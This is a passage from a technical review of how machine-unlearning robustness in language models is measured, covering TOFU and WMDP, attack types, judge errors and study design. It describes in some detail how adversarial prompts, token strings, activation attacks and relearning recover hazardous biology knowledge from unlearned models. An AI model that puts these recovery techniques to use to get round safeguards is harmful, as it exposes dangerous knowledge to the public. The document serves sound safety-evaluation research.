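Across the other five styles combined, RMU leaked only two more answers out of 200 than AltPO. AltPO leaked the most of any method on three of those styles and the least on multiple choice. The same models could therefore have ranked differently with a different selection of prompts.

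The two RMU models may also have differed in how well they could still write. In an example from Rybak and colleagues, RMU answered a plain question with a meaningless string of letters. In two examples from the later study, it wrote fluent but false answers, describing an invented novelist as an author of programming manuals. A model that can't write a sentence will leak less. Fluent false answers can raise the leak count if the judge is lenient, and the judge did count some of them in a small audit in the later study.

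The low threshold for what counted as a leak may also have pushed the scores closer together. All four methods scored within 15 percentage points of the model with no unlearning, so some of the differences between them may be noise.

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* also compared leakage question by question. When matched by question and prompt style, the scores of any two methods correlated at between −0.02 and 0.29, so facts that leaked after one method often did not leak after another. Each method may leave different facts exposed, but the low correlations could also reflect noise, because the search generated separate prompts for each model and each comparison used a single score per model.

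When the researchers asked the questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, the differences between methods almost disappeared. Only 33 of 1,116 replies counted as leaks, and all four methods leaked 10% of the answers in German, 5% in Spanish and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. The researchers also scored these replies by word overlap instead of using the judge, so the low rates are not directly comparable with those of the attacks.

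### Access to the weights

Rybak and colleagues retrained models from only two methods, which is too few for a ranking. Che and colleagues provide a better comparison, with the best checkpoint from each of eight methods on WMDP. They list each model's accuracy after the most effective input attack and after the most effective tampering attack, which was usually retraining. The rank correlation between these two sets of accuracies is about −0.16.

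GradDiff contributes most to the disagreement. It held up best against input attacks, which raised its accuracy only to 27%, but tampering raised its accuracy to 67%, the second-highest result. RMU was the third least resistant to input attacks but the second most resistant to tampering. Other methods were more consistent, with ELM near the top of both rankings and TAR near the bottom.

The GradDiff and TAR models had lost most of their ability to hold a conversation, so general damage could have distorted their results. Leaving them out changes the correlation only slightly, from −0.16 to −0.23. But with only eight methods in the full set, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6. Six of the eight tampering results also lie between 64% and 71%, so much of the ranking depends on small differences.

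Agreement was weak even without access to the weights. Accuracy on plain questions had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with accuracy after the best input attack, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 in the WMDP results from Rybak and colleagues. The main exception was again a single method, ELM, which had the lowest accuracy on plain questions (24%) and the second highest after an input attack (38%). Because Che and colleagues had selected the best checkpoint of each method, accuracy on plain questions ranged only from 24% to 32%, which left little variation for any other test to correlate with.

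Across all 65 checkpoints, several tampering attacks correlated positively with the best input attack. This doesn't contradict the −0.16 from the comparison between methods, because the 65 checkpoints include light and heavy versions of the same methods, and a shared effect of unlearning strength can produce a positive correlation. Che and colleagues also caution that the checkpoints are not independent. Someone choosing between finished methods needs the comparison between methods, which has an effective sample size of about eight.

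Fan and colleagues found a positive relationship between jailbreaks and in-domain relearning. This is stronger counter-evidence because it comes from 12 methods. However, four of these include an added defense, and a sample with fewer defended methods might show less agreement.

How someone uses their access to the weights also matters. Fan and colleagues repeated their comparison of NPO and RMU on a second starting model, Qwen2.5-14B, and measured how much of the forgotten material returned after different kinds of training:

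| Score on forgotten material after training on | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| **Text from the forget set** | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| **Mathematics problems** | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| **Judging whether one sentence implies another** | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| **Judging the sentiment of film reviews** | 0.53 | 0.36 |

NPO was more robust than RMU to training on the forget set, but RMU was more robust to all three kinds of unrelated training, which matches the reversal on Llama. The original evidence for the reversal came from one starting model, so this result makes the reversal more credible, at least for these two methods. General damage to the model could still be the cause. After unlearning, the NPO model scored 0 on the mathematics problems and the RMU model scored 0.90, so ordinary training had much more to repair in the NPO model.

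### Which differences matter

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Different benchmarks use different facts, models and scorers, and the two TOFU studies share little except the source of their questions. The evidence that format matters is better because some researchers changed little else. They moved the correct answer to a different position or scored the text of an answer instead of its letter. The low correlation between input and tampering attacks could reflect a real difference between traits, or it could be a result of having only eight methods.

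Among tests that score a model's replies, the type of attack affects rankings less than we would expect if robustness were several constructs. When Rybak and colleagues kept the models, questions and scorer the same, asking once, sampling 1,000 times and searching adaptively ranked the removal methods similarly. This supports treating the three attacks as versions of one test that differ in sensitivity, unless a larger study finds otherwise.

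Someone who believes in a single construct could also attribute the format effects to bad scorers. This explanation fits a model that always chooses A, because its score reflects a habit unrelated to the forgotten facts. It fits IdkNLL less well, because its low word overlap and high answer probability are both accurate. The model rarely states the answer but still assigns it a high probability. The low overlap matters to someone who wants the model to stop disclosing something, while the high probability matters to a developer who is about to publish the weights.

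## Was the recovered knowledge left in the model?

Recovery tests count correct answers, but a correct answer doesn't always come from knowledge that survived unlearning. The model may have guessed it or learned it during the test. A faulty judge can also mark a wrong answer correct. These errors affect how robust each removal method looks and how strongly the tests correlate.

### Lucky guesses

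A reference model's score shows how far a model can get without the removed knowledge. Besides the bus number, 669, the reference model that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested produced two other figures from news articles it had never seen: 100 gigabytes of stolen data and 11,000 job cuts at Vodafone. Each appeared in the most revealing of 128 replies. A model might well produce a round number like 100 by chance. The number of job cuts is harder to guess, and the model may have learned it from other text.

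On TOFU, at the most random decoding settings, the reference model's leakage score was 17% with a single reply and 62% with 128 replies. The original model, which had learned all the authors, scored 29% and 89%. The reference model reached 70% of the original model's score at 128 replies because guessing raises the score quickly when a test keeps only the best reply.

Some answers are much harder to guess. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked for the full name of an invented author born in Tel Aviv on a given date. Even the most revealing of the reference model's 128 replies gave the wrong name, Amos Golan. A model unlearned with NPO gave the right name, Moshe Ben-David, which is much better evidence that the knowledge was still in the model.

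*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* uses a weaker example to illustrate the danger of adversarial questions. A SimNPO model correctly answered that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait. The surname means "the Kuwaiti", so someone who had never heard of him might give the same answer. The reply matched the stored answer word for word, but most of it repeats the question. Another reply counted as a leak because it said that an author named Basil is male.

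For comparison, the study also attacked the model without unlearning, but it didn't attack a model that had never learned about the authors. Its success rates therefore include an unknown share of correct guesses. Guessing can't explain all the successes, though, because one NPO model reproduced a 27-word sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing.

### What the test can teach

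The text used in a retraining test may help a model answer the test questions even if the text doesn't contain the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* demonstrates this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU. The researchers created 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's authors, trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it had no earlier knowledge of the authors to recover. The researchers attribute the gain to spurious patterns shared by the questions. Practice with the multiple-choice format may also have helped.

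Prompts can carry information too. In one attack on WMDP models, software with access to the weights searches for a string of 100 tokens to put before every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits.

Each answer to a four-choice question takes two bits, so encoding the correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

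The string could therefore, in principle, contain all the answers that the attack appeared to recover, though this doesn't show that it did. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it didn't use most of the answers directly. But it also favored strings that made the unlearned model's activations resemble those of the original model, which can answer the questions.

The researchers tested the idea by training a small Llama model on WMDP's biology questions until it had memorized them. They searched for a string that worked well on this model, then used it on the ordinary model, which had not memorized the questions. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, and they conclude that a string can inject knowledge. However, the ordinary model already knew some biology, and the string may have helped it use that knowledge. Repeating the experiment with a model that had memorized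 wrong answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

The apparent recovery also depended on the answer format. With such a string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers took the letter it gave the highest probability as its answer, but 26.3% when they checked its written answers. In another test, they searched for the shortest prompt that made each model produce the correct answer. When the models had to write out the answer, the search succeeded more often on NPO models than on the original model. Unlearning can't have added the knowledge, so the test must partly measure how easily a prompt can steer the model.

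The researchers recommend that tests add as little information as possible and that attackers work within a fixed "injection budget". This budget is hard to measure, because the number of bits in a prompt is a poor guide to how much of it a model can use.

### Retraining without the answers

One safeguard is to retrain on text from which the model could not learn the answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained Phi-1.5 on TOFU and then used gradient ascent to make it forget ten authors. The researchers picked one book by each author and removed every question that mentioned it from the retraining text. After light unlearning, retraining on the rest brought back more than 70% of the removed titles, but heavier unlearning made them harder to recover.

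A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never learned about the authors produced none of the titles when given the same retraining text. This is strong evidence that the titles were still in the unlearned model. The question format also matters, since training on some TOFU questions helped an untaught Phi-1.5 choose among four options but didn't help it name a book.

The evidence from WMDP is weaker. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write general background on the test subjects and to remove any direct answers. Training an NPO model on this text raised the score for its written answers from 1 to 5.08 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.92 for the original model. They had no copy of the model without the hazardous knowledge, so they couldn't check how much the model had learned from the background text. GPT-4 scored the answers, and may have given credit for fluency and relevance as well as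 correctness.

A low score after retraining doesn't mean the knowledge is gone. Retraining raised an RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy from 31% to 48%, close to the original 52%, but the score for its written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, and most of those answers still repeated a single token. When an attacker who knew which layer RMU had altered also reset that layer, the written score reached 4.84. The answer format can therefore make recovery look too small as well as too large.

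In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), the safeguard is to retrain on some forgotten facts and test on others that can't be worked out from them. For example, knowing when one event happened says little about whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Deeb and Roger define removal as

I(unlearned weights; answer) = 0,

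where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. If the organization had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from randomness in training. This is a definition of irrecoverability rather than indistinguishability. A model that declined every question about the organization could satisfy it, although an observer would notice the refusals.

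They divided each set of facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four groups after unlearning, and tested it on the fifth. The facts included dates of historical events and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. For facts learned in ordinary training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. This held for each unlearning method they tested, as long as the method did little damage to other abilities. This is strong evidence that much of the knowledge current methods appear to remove stays in the model.

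The 88% is a ratio of accuracies, so it still includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model answers 60% of four-choice questions correctly and the retrained one answers 53%, a ratio of 0.88. A model that guessed every answer would score 25%, which gives a ratio of 0.42 with no knowledge. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to correct for guessing gives 28 ÷ 35, or 0.80.

Deeb and Roger also created random birthdays for made-up people, which can't be inferred from other facts, and confirmed that learning some didn't help with the rest. These birthdays allow the cleanest control, but they may be less realistic than other facts because they had to be added through extra training. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning can look more robust on facts added this way than it is for knowledge from ordinary training.

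### The form of the retraining text

Even if retraining teaches the model no answers, the amount of knowledge it recovers depends on the text used. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR (unrelated to the method BLUR-NPO) with retraining texts at three levels of relevance to the forgotten subject. For Harry Potter, these are text about Harry, text about wizards and magic, and meaningless filler. Recovery appeared to increase with relevance.

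*Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes this interpretation. The three texts differ in length, so one full pass through each takes a different number of training steps. When the researchers trained on every text for the same number of steps and used the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even training on the filler recovered about as much as training on the other texts.

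They then used TOFU to test whether retraining recovers more when the text matches the subject of the forgotten material or its sentence form. The model had to give the full names of forgotten authors. One retraining text asked other questions about the same authors and included the missing names. The other asked for the full names of different authors and never mentioned the missing ones, yet it consistently recovered more. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, this second text quickly restored the names, while the first recovered nothing.

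The reason seems to be that unlearning suppresses stock phrases, such as "The full name of the author is", more than the names that follow them. Retraining on similar sentences restores the phrase, which brings the name back. When the researchers reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the model had to forget the names themselves. After 50 steps of this unlearning, retraining no longer recovered them.

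Recovering the names is good evidence that they survived the original unlearning, because the test required an exact full name and the matching questions didn't contain it. But the recovery rate is a poor measure of how much knowledge was left, because the same model can look robust or fragile depending on whether the retraining text restores the right phrase.

The subject of the retraining text may matter more on other benchmarks. In a WMDP experiment from *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retraining on relevant English text raised multiple-choice accuracy from 25% to 48%, and relevant German text raised it to 44%. Gibberish had no effect. The German text shared a subject with the English test questions but little of their wording. It may also have taught the model something about the subject, a possibility the TOFU experiment was better able to rule out.

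### Judges that give credit for wrong answers

Deciding whether a model's reply contains the right answer can be difficult. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, one of the researchers checked ten of the judge's decisions without seeing its scores and agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a false answer as a leak, and in one it had missed a correct answer.

The researchers chose the ten replies to cover different methods and attacks, and don't present the audit as an estimate of the judge's accuracy. Even if the ten had been a random sample, seven agreements would be compatible with a true agreement rate from about 35% to 93%.

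No threshold for a leak would have matched the human's judgments on more than eight of the ten replies. The judge gave 0.74 to a reply that got both of an author's parents' jobs wrong, but only 0.63 to the correct 27-word sentence. It gave 0.19, just below the threshold of 0.2, to a correct answer followed by a long string of disclaimers.

The researchers also point out that the judge's scores correlated at 0.92 with ROUGE-L over all 1,280 replies. This doesn't show that the judge was accurate, because a wrong answer can score highly on ROUGE-L, as the Brekkhus and Bergen example showed. The reply about the parents' jobs is another case, because it contains 11 of the 14 words in the stored answer in the right order. The judge may have given it a high score because of these shared words, and the high correlation could partly reflect the same mistake in both measures.

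The implication check that Reisizadeh and colleagues used on TOFU should avoid this mistake, but it may be too strict. The original model had trained on the answers, yet its greedy replies passed the check on only 34% of the questions. Either the model had learned surprisingly little or the check rejected many correct replies.

False credits matter more when the model gets many attempts. If a judge accepts 1% of wrong replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of 128 wrong replies 72% of the time. An adaptive search makes this worse because it keeps the questions whose replies score highest. Some of these replies will be close to the answer, but others will be wrong in ways that the judge scores too highly.

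### Subtracting the reference model's score

Excess recovery is a model's score minus a reference model's score on the same test. The subtraction can correct for much of the score gained from lucky guesses, the retraining text or judging errors, because the reference model's score includes these too.

The correction can reverse a ranking when the models have different references. Suppose two companies unlearn the same facts from different models, and Model X guesses better than Model Y because it has more general knowledge:

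| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Recovered from the unlearned model** | 50% | 35% |
| **Recovered from its reference model** | 45% | 10% |
| **Excess recovery** | 5 points | 25 points |

Model Y looks more robust before the correction, but Model X does afterwards.

If the methods share a reference model, subtraction takes the same amount from each score and can't change their order. The order can change, however, if the goal is to match the reference rather than to leak as little as possible. These are some of the TOFU results from Reisizadeh and colleagues at 128 replies, where the reference model scored 0.622:

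| Method | Leakage | Excess over the reference | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RULE-GradDiff** | 0.041 | −0.581 | 0.581 |
| **BLUR-NPO** | 0.552 | −0.070 | 0.070 |
| **LoUK** | 0.602 | −0.020 | 0.020 |
| **NPO** | 0.745 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| **GradDiff** | 0.835 | 0.213 | 0.213 |

RULE-GradDiff leaks least but is furthest from the reference, while LoUK is closest. Across all seven unlearning methods in the source table, the rankings by leakage and distance have a correlation of −0.32.

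The RULE-GradDiff model has a negative excess because it makes far fewer lucky guesses than the reference does. Its training may have caused this by penalizing every reply that came close to the answer. The correction is unreliable here because it assumes that the unlearned model would make as many lucky guesses as the reference. If unlearning has suppressed guesses, a model could score below the reference and still retain some of the knowledge.

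Subtraction can also understate the knowledge that is left. Suppose a model either knows an answer or, if it doesn't, has the same 62.2% chance as the reference of guessing it within 128 replies. To reach NPO's score of 0.745, it would have to know about 33% of the answers:

(0.745 − 0.622) ÷ (1 − 0.622) = 0.33.

The simple difference is only 0.12. Real questions vary in how easy they are to guess, so 33% is only a rough figure.

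### How these errors change correlations

Adding the same amount to every model's score doesn't change the correlations between tests, so subtracting a shared reference score can't correct them. Errors that vary from model to model can distort the correlations, and their effect depends on whether the tests share those errors.

Suppose two tests measure unrelated traits, but lucky guesses add to both scores. Some models write fluent guesses and others produce gibberish, so the contribution varies between models. If it varies as much as each trait does and is unrelated to them, then

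correlation = shared variance ÷ total variance = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5.

Errors that the tests don't share make each test less reliable, which can make one construct look like two. For example, two tests of the same trait with reliabilities of 0.5 would correlate at only 0.5. Errors that the tests do share can make two constructs look like one.

Guessing is most likely to raise correlations between sampling and adaptive attacks, because both give the model many chances to answer the same questions. Anything the retraining text teaches affects only retraining tests. This tends to lower their correlations with other kinds of tests, but it can raise the correlation between two retraining tests that use similar text.

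The choice of judge can raise or lower the correlation between two tests. On TOFU, scores from 1,000 random replies and from the adaptive search had a correlation of 0.98. Part of that could come from answers that were easy to guess, or that the judge wrongly credited, and that counted in both tests. If the tests had used different judges, each judge's own errors could have lowered the correlation, even with the same replies from the models.

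## What study could count the constructs?

Better scorers and controls would make the correlations between tests more trustworthy, but existing data would still not show how many constructs the tests measure. Even the comparison by Fan and colleagues covers only 12 unlearning methods. Other researchers enlarge the sample by saving several versions of each model, or keep only the models that already look successful. Both practices can change the apparent number of constructs.

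### Checkpoints from one training run

Checkpoints from a single unlearning run share a method, a starting model and a forget set. They differ mainly in how far unlearning has gone. Suppose a tester saves a light, a medium and a heavy version from each of four invented methods, then measures the percentage of forgotten answers that stay hidden. In each cell, the first number is for repeated sampling and the second is for retraining:

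| | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Method A** | 30, 30 | 60, 60 | 90, 90 | 60, 60 |
| **Method B** | 30, 10 | 60, 40 | 90, 70 | 60, 40 |
| **Method C** | 10, 30 | 40, 60 | 70, 90 | 40, 60 |
| **Method D** | 10, 10 | 40, 40 | 70, 70 | 40, 40 |

Within every method, the two scores rise together and have a correlation of 1. Across all 12 checkpoints the correlation is 0.86, so a factor analysis would find a strong common factor. But across the four methods' average scores the correlation is zero, so how well a method does against sampling doesn't predict how well it does against retraining. Saving 30 checkpoints per method would make the 0.86 look very precise, but there would still be only four methods to compare.

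Both kinds of correlation are worth reporting. A single construct should produce both, but a strong correlation within methods could also come from separate constructs if longer unlearning helps against both attacks.

The choice of unit can change a study's conclusion. Zhu predicted that adjusting AI benchmark scores for release date would lower the first factor's share of the common variation by at least 15 percentage points. The drop was 14.9 points when each reasoning setting of a model counted as a separate entry, so the prediction failed. The drop was 24.1 points with one entry per model, so the prediction succeeded.

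Separately trained models can also be related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that mistakes were more alike among models that shared a company or architecture or were close in size. All 65 models that Che and colleagues attacked descend from a single Llama model, so the pattern they found may be partly specific to that model.

### Sampling error

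To find the 95% interval for a correlation r from n independent models, a researcher can convert it to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)),

add and subtract 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), and convert both results back. For a correlation of 0.8, the interval runs from 0.69 to 0.87 with 65 independent models and from 0.22 to 0.96 with eight. For a comparison between methods, data like those of Che and colleagues are much closer to the second case. An interval from 0.22 to 0.96 is compatible with two nearly unrelated traits and with a single one.

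*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that scores on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks after adjusting for general knowledge. The interval calculated at the level of organizations ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

### Selection

Researchers often drop models that have forgotten too little, since nobody would release them as unlearned. This narrows the range of forget scores and usually lowers their correlation with other tests. If selection shrinks the standard deviation of the forget score to a fraction u of its original value, the new correlation is

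r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

provided that the relationship is linear and equally noisy throughout. With r = 0.8 and u = 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.55. A researcher who saw only the selected models might conclude that the tests measure different things.

Selecting models by a combination of scores can even create a correlation. Suppose models score 1 or 0 on each of two unrelated tests, and all four combinations are equally common. If researchers discard the models that score 0 on both, the correlation among the remaining models is −0.5. Something similar could happen when researchers publish only methods with a good overall score. Kearns raises a related doubt about ordinary language models, because companies may release only those that did well in internal tests.

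Dorna and colleagues were measuring the robustness of metrics, so they could reasonably drop models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and models that did not count as unlearned on the metric under study. A study of constructs should test the full range of models and report the correlations across all of them, then again for only those a developer might release.

### Crossing attacks with answer formats

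The study needs to test every attack in every answer format, because the benchmarks used by Desai and colleagues did not cover every combination. One workable design combines four attacks (a plain question, repeated sampling, adaptive search and retraining) with three formats (choosing a letter, completing a sentence and writing a free answer), which gives 12 scores per model.

A larger matrix also helps to separate traits from formats. The invented matrix of silence and resistance had only six correlations, but a model with two trait factors and two format factors has ten unknowns: eight loadings, one correlation between the traits and one between the formats. So two very different sets of values fitted the matrix exactly. Twelve scores give 66 correlations for 33 unknowns, which makes a stable solution possible but doesn't guarantee one.

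Some details of the tests matter as much as the grid:

- Sampling and adaptive search should get the same number of attempts.
- Each test should run on two halves of the forget set. Correlating the sampling score from one half with the retraining score from the other prevents a few easy questions from raising both.
- At least two judges should score the free answers, to limit shared errors.
- The researchers should ask retain-set questions in all three formats before and after each attack. This would show whether a model resisted because it was damaged, and whether retraining repaired the damage.

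### Repeating the training as well as the test

Running a test twice on one model shows how noisy the test is, but not how much the result depends on that particular model. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separate two sources of chance. One is the original training, which produces a slightly different starting model each time. The other is the unlearning run. With I starting models and J unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

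(V_train + V_unlearn ÷ J) ÷ I,

where V_train is the variance that comes from the original training and V_unlearn the variance that comes from unlearning.

Suppose V_train is 6 and V_unlearn is 4. Ten unlearning runs from one starting model give a variance of 6.4, and more runs from that model could not bring it below 6. Ten runs split evenly across five starting models give a variance of 1.6.

Most studies use only one starting model. Lanyon and colleagues ran image-classification experiments with 75 starting models and ten unlearning runs from each. They found that the results of most methods varied more with the starting model than with the unlearning run, and they report that the problem extends to language models.

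They also derive the best number of runs per starting model for a fixed budget:

J = √((V_unlearn ÷ V_train) × (cost of training ÷ cost of unlearning)), rounded up.

With the variances above and training that takes six times as long as unlearning, J is 2. On TOFU, Lanyon and colleagues trained a new 1-billion-parameter starting model in about ten minutes, so repeating the training is practical. Repeating it is usually impractical for knowledge that a model learned from years of internet text, so a study would have to use different existing models instead.

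Researchers should estimate reliability separately for light and heavy unlearning. When Yu and colleagues repeated an experiment with four random seeds, the results were close for the first few unlearning steps, then spread apart. Heavily unlearned models could therefore show weaker correlations between tests only because their scores are noisier.

### Models that never learned the material

TOFU provides a reference model, but WMDP doesn't, and the study needs both kinds of forget set. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) offer a substitute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They left the text unfiltered for one model and, for the others, first removed documents that contained terms related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents and had no noticeable effect on unrelated abilities.

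The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. A study could apply every unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the results with its filtered counterparts. These are only approximate references, because the filter also removed some harmless biology and probably missed some relevant text.

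These models can also help identify tests whose scores depend on something other than the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that attacks on the activations were surprisingly effective against filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not when each possible answer was scored separately, without showing the model the full list. They suspect that the models learned multiple-choice tricks from the attack. Always picking the longest answer, for example, gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. To reduce the problem, they removed every question that three other models all guessed correctly from the options alone, which left 868.

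O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, which is the method that Che and colleagues call representation rerouting, to both filtered and unfiltered models. This gives four groups, in which the knowledge is either largely absent or present and the route to it is either disturbed or open:

| | No circuit breaking | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfiltered training text** | Knowledge present, route open | Knowledge present, route disturbed |
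| **Filtered training text** | Knowledge largely absent, route open | Knowledge largely absent, route disturbed |

Circuit breaking made the filtered models, which had never learned the material, more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to attacks on the activations. If these tests measured only how much knowledge is left, circuit breaking should have made no difference to those models. The tests must partly measure something else, perhaps skill at guessing or the ability to process any text about biology.

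The ranking of the two safeguards also depended on the test. Circuit breaking alone did slightly better than filtering alone on multiple-choice questions, but filtering did slightly better when the researchers scored each answer separately. After training on unrelated Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly regained the knowledge and the filtered models did not. When a prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it, while the circuit-broken models still resisted answering. Running all 12 tests on the four groups would show which scores depend on what a model knows and which depend on how the knowledge was removed.

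### How many methods, and how many models?

Two released collections could serve as a pilot. Dorna and colleagues released more than 450 checkpoints, including 30 models trained with the facts to be forgotten, 30 trained without them and roughly 400 unlearned ones. Che and colleagues released 64 models. Together the collections contain more than 500 models but only 14 unlearning methods, counting GradDiff and RMU once each because they appear in both. Even if all 14 methods were independent and had the same starting model and forget set, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.8 across methods would run from 0.47 to 0.93. The collections are better suited to estimating reliability and correlations within methods.

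The researchers also have to decide how high a correlation must be before they treat two tests as measures of one construct. If they require the whole confidence interval to lie above 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.95 would meet this rule with about 33 independent methods. The study would actually need more methods than that, because correcting for unreliability widens the interval and because a closely related pair such as NPO and SimNPO counts as fewer than two independent methods.

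A study with 35 methods, three starting models, two forget sets, two trained copies of each and three unlearning strengths would need 1,260 unlearned models. For WMDP, the two copies would be two unlearning runs. The adaptive search would require the most computation. At the full search budget that Rybak and colleagues used, 400 questions could take 1.7 million replies per model. With 50 questions and 400 attempts at each, the whole study would need about 25 million replies per answer format. This would reduce precision, but averaging over the 36 models for each method would make up for some of the loss.

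The researchers should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related models. Desai and colleagues did this with 31 model families, repeatedly drawing families at random, with all their members, and recalculating the correlations each time. In this study, the researchers would group models by family of unlearning method and check separately whether the results hold for each starting model and forget set.

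### Which factor models to compare

At least four explanations of the 12 scores are worth comparing:

| Factor model | What produces the scores |
|---|---|
| **One factor** | A single quantity affects all 12 scores |
| **Correlated factors** | Each attack has its own factor, and the factors may correlate |
| **General and specific factors** | One factor affects all 12 scores, and each attack has an additional factor of its own |
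| **Format factors added** | Any of the above, plus a factor for each answer format |

Each model should also include unlearning strength as a possible cause, as Kearns did with model size.

More complicated models nearly always fit better, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. Kearns used two, one of which is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2 × number of estimated quantities − 2 × log-likelihood,

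where the log-likelihood measures how well the model fits and a lower AIC is better. Related checkpoints distort this comparison as well. Copying every row of the data doubles the difference in log-likelihood between two factor models but leaves the penalty unchanged. A large pool of near-copies therefore favors extra factors that a sample of independent models might not support.

As a second check, the researchers could set aside several unlearning methods, hide their retraining scores in every format, and predict those scores from the methods' scores on the other attacks. If several factors predict no better than one, the extra factors have little practical value. Zhu recommends pairing this kind of test with factor analysis.

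Desai and colleagues also ran a question-level check that would suit this study. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the models' right-or-wrong results and predicted them twice, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. For unlearning, the "ability" would be a model's resistance to an attack, and each result would show whether a given fact leaked. If separate resistances predicted the hidden results better, that would suggest that the attacks measure different traits.

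However, their statistical model assumes that the same questions are hard for every language model. The question-by-question results in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* cast doubt on this assumption, and Desai and colleagues warn that it doesn't hold for every benchmark they studied.

### What each view predicts

The researchers should write down their predictions and thresholds before they see the scores, as Zhu did. The three views of robustness differ enough to make this possible. The correlations in this table are between methods, after correction for unreliability, format and general damage:

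| View | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **One construct: how much knowledge is left** | All attacks correlate at close to 1, and one factor predicts hidden scores as well as several do | Two attacks whose correlation is clearly below 0.9, or two families of methods that keep swapping ranks between attacks on new starting models and forget sets |
| **Several constructs: resistance to each kind of attack** | Scores for one attack in different formats agree better than scores for different attacks in one format, and separate factors improve prediction | Correlations between all attacks that are clearly above 0.9, with no improvement from separate factors |
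| **Relative: a model, a standard and an attacker** | Rankings change with the reference model or with the attacker's access and effort, and factors found with one set of attackers don't predict results for others | Rankings that stay the same across standards and attackers, and factors that predict attacks the study had not used |

The study could partly support more than one view. If a general factor accounted for most of the differences between methods but retraining also had its own factor, the amount of knowledge left in the model would matter for every attack, and developers would still need a separate retraining test. Sampling and adaptive search might share a factor, since they ranked methods almost identically in Rybak and colleagues' results.

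The relative view is the hardest to refute because it is partly a definition. If one factor predicted the results of every attack, that would count against the claim that robustness has no meaning without a particular attacker, but it would not settle whether an unlearned model should match a reference model or never reveal the answer.

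## How to design a valid removal test suite

A developer deciding whether to release an unlearned model can't wait for a study of more than a thousand other unlearned models. The existing evidence is enough to design a useful test suite, as long as the developer decides in advance what counts as passing.

### Start with the claim and the attacker

A testable claim about removal specifies the knowledge, the aim of the removal, and the attacker's access and resources. "The model has forgotten Oda Brekkhus" is too vague to test. A company might instead claim that someone who sends its chatbot 1,000 questions is no more likely to learn Brekkhus's birthplace than if the model had never seen her biography.

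*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) shows how precise such a statement can be. Its attacker works from the outside but knows the initial model and the order in which the training examples appeared. The audit produces a lower bound on ε, which measures how easily an observer can distinguish an unlearned model from the reference model. For example, it might find that "ε is above 2 with 95% confidence". A high bound is direct evidence that the removal is weak, but a low one means only that this audit didn't find a problem.

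The claim also determines which tests are relevant. Retraining the model gives the company little information about users who will never have the weights. A score that always improves with more forgetting can't support a claim of indistinguishability.

### Choose tests that can disagree

Each claim needs at least two tests with different answer formats and scorers, since tests that share a method may agree only because of it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes models that still gave the private information in other words, even though their probability, ROUGE-L and truth ratio scores were close to zero, which looked like successful removal. All three scores compare the model with fixed wordings of the answer, so using them together protects little better than using one. A judge that grades meaning could catch the leak, and a word-based score could catch some of the judge's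 mistakes.

The questions should vary too. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) made a model forget a fantasy novel and computed seven metrics on the forget set and on new text with related meaning but very different wording. The metrics showed more forgetting on the forget set than on the new text in all four runs, which used different random seeds.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found a similar gap in small models they had trained on invented facts. They selected unlearned models that closely matched the reference on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings of the forgotten facts, the average loss was 2.82 below the level for facts the models had never learned, so the models still had some of the knowledge.

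### Try the suite on models with known status

Before using a test on an unlearned model, the tester should check that the original model fails it and the reference passes. Yang and Yeung applied this check to their own test suite, which required no sign of leftover knowledge, little damage to retained facts, and little lasting damage after the model relearned the forgotten ones.

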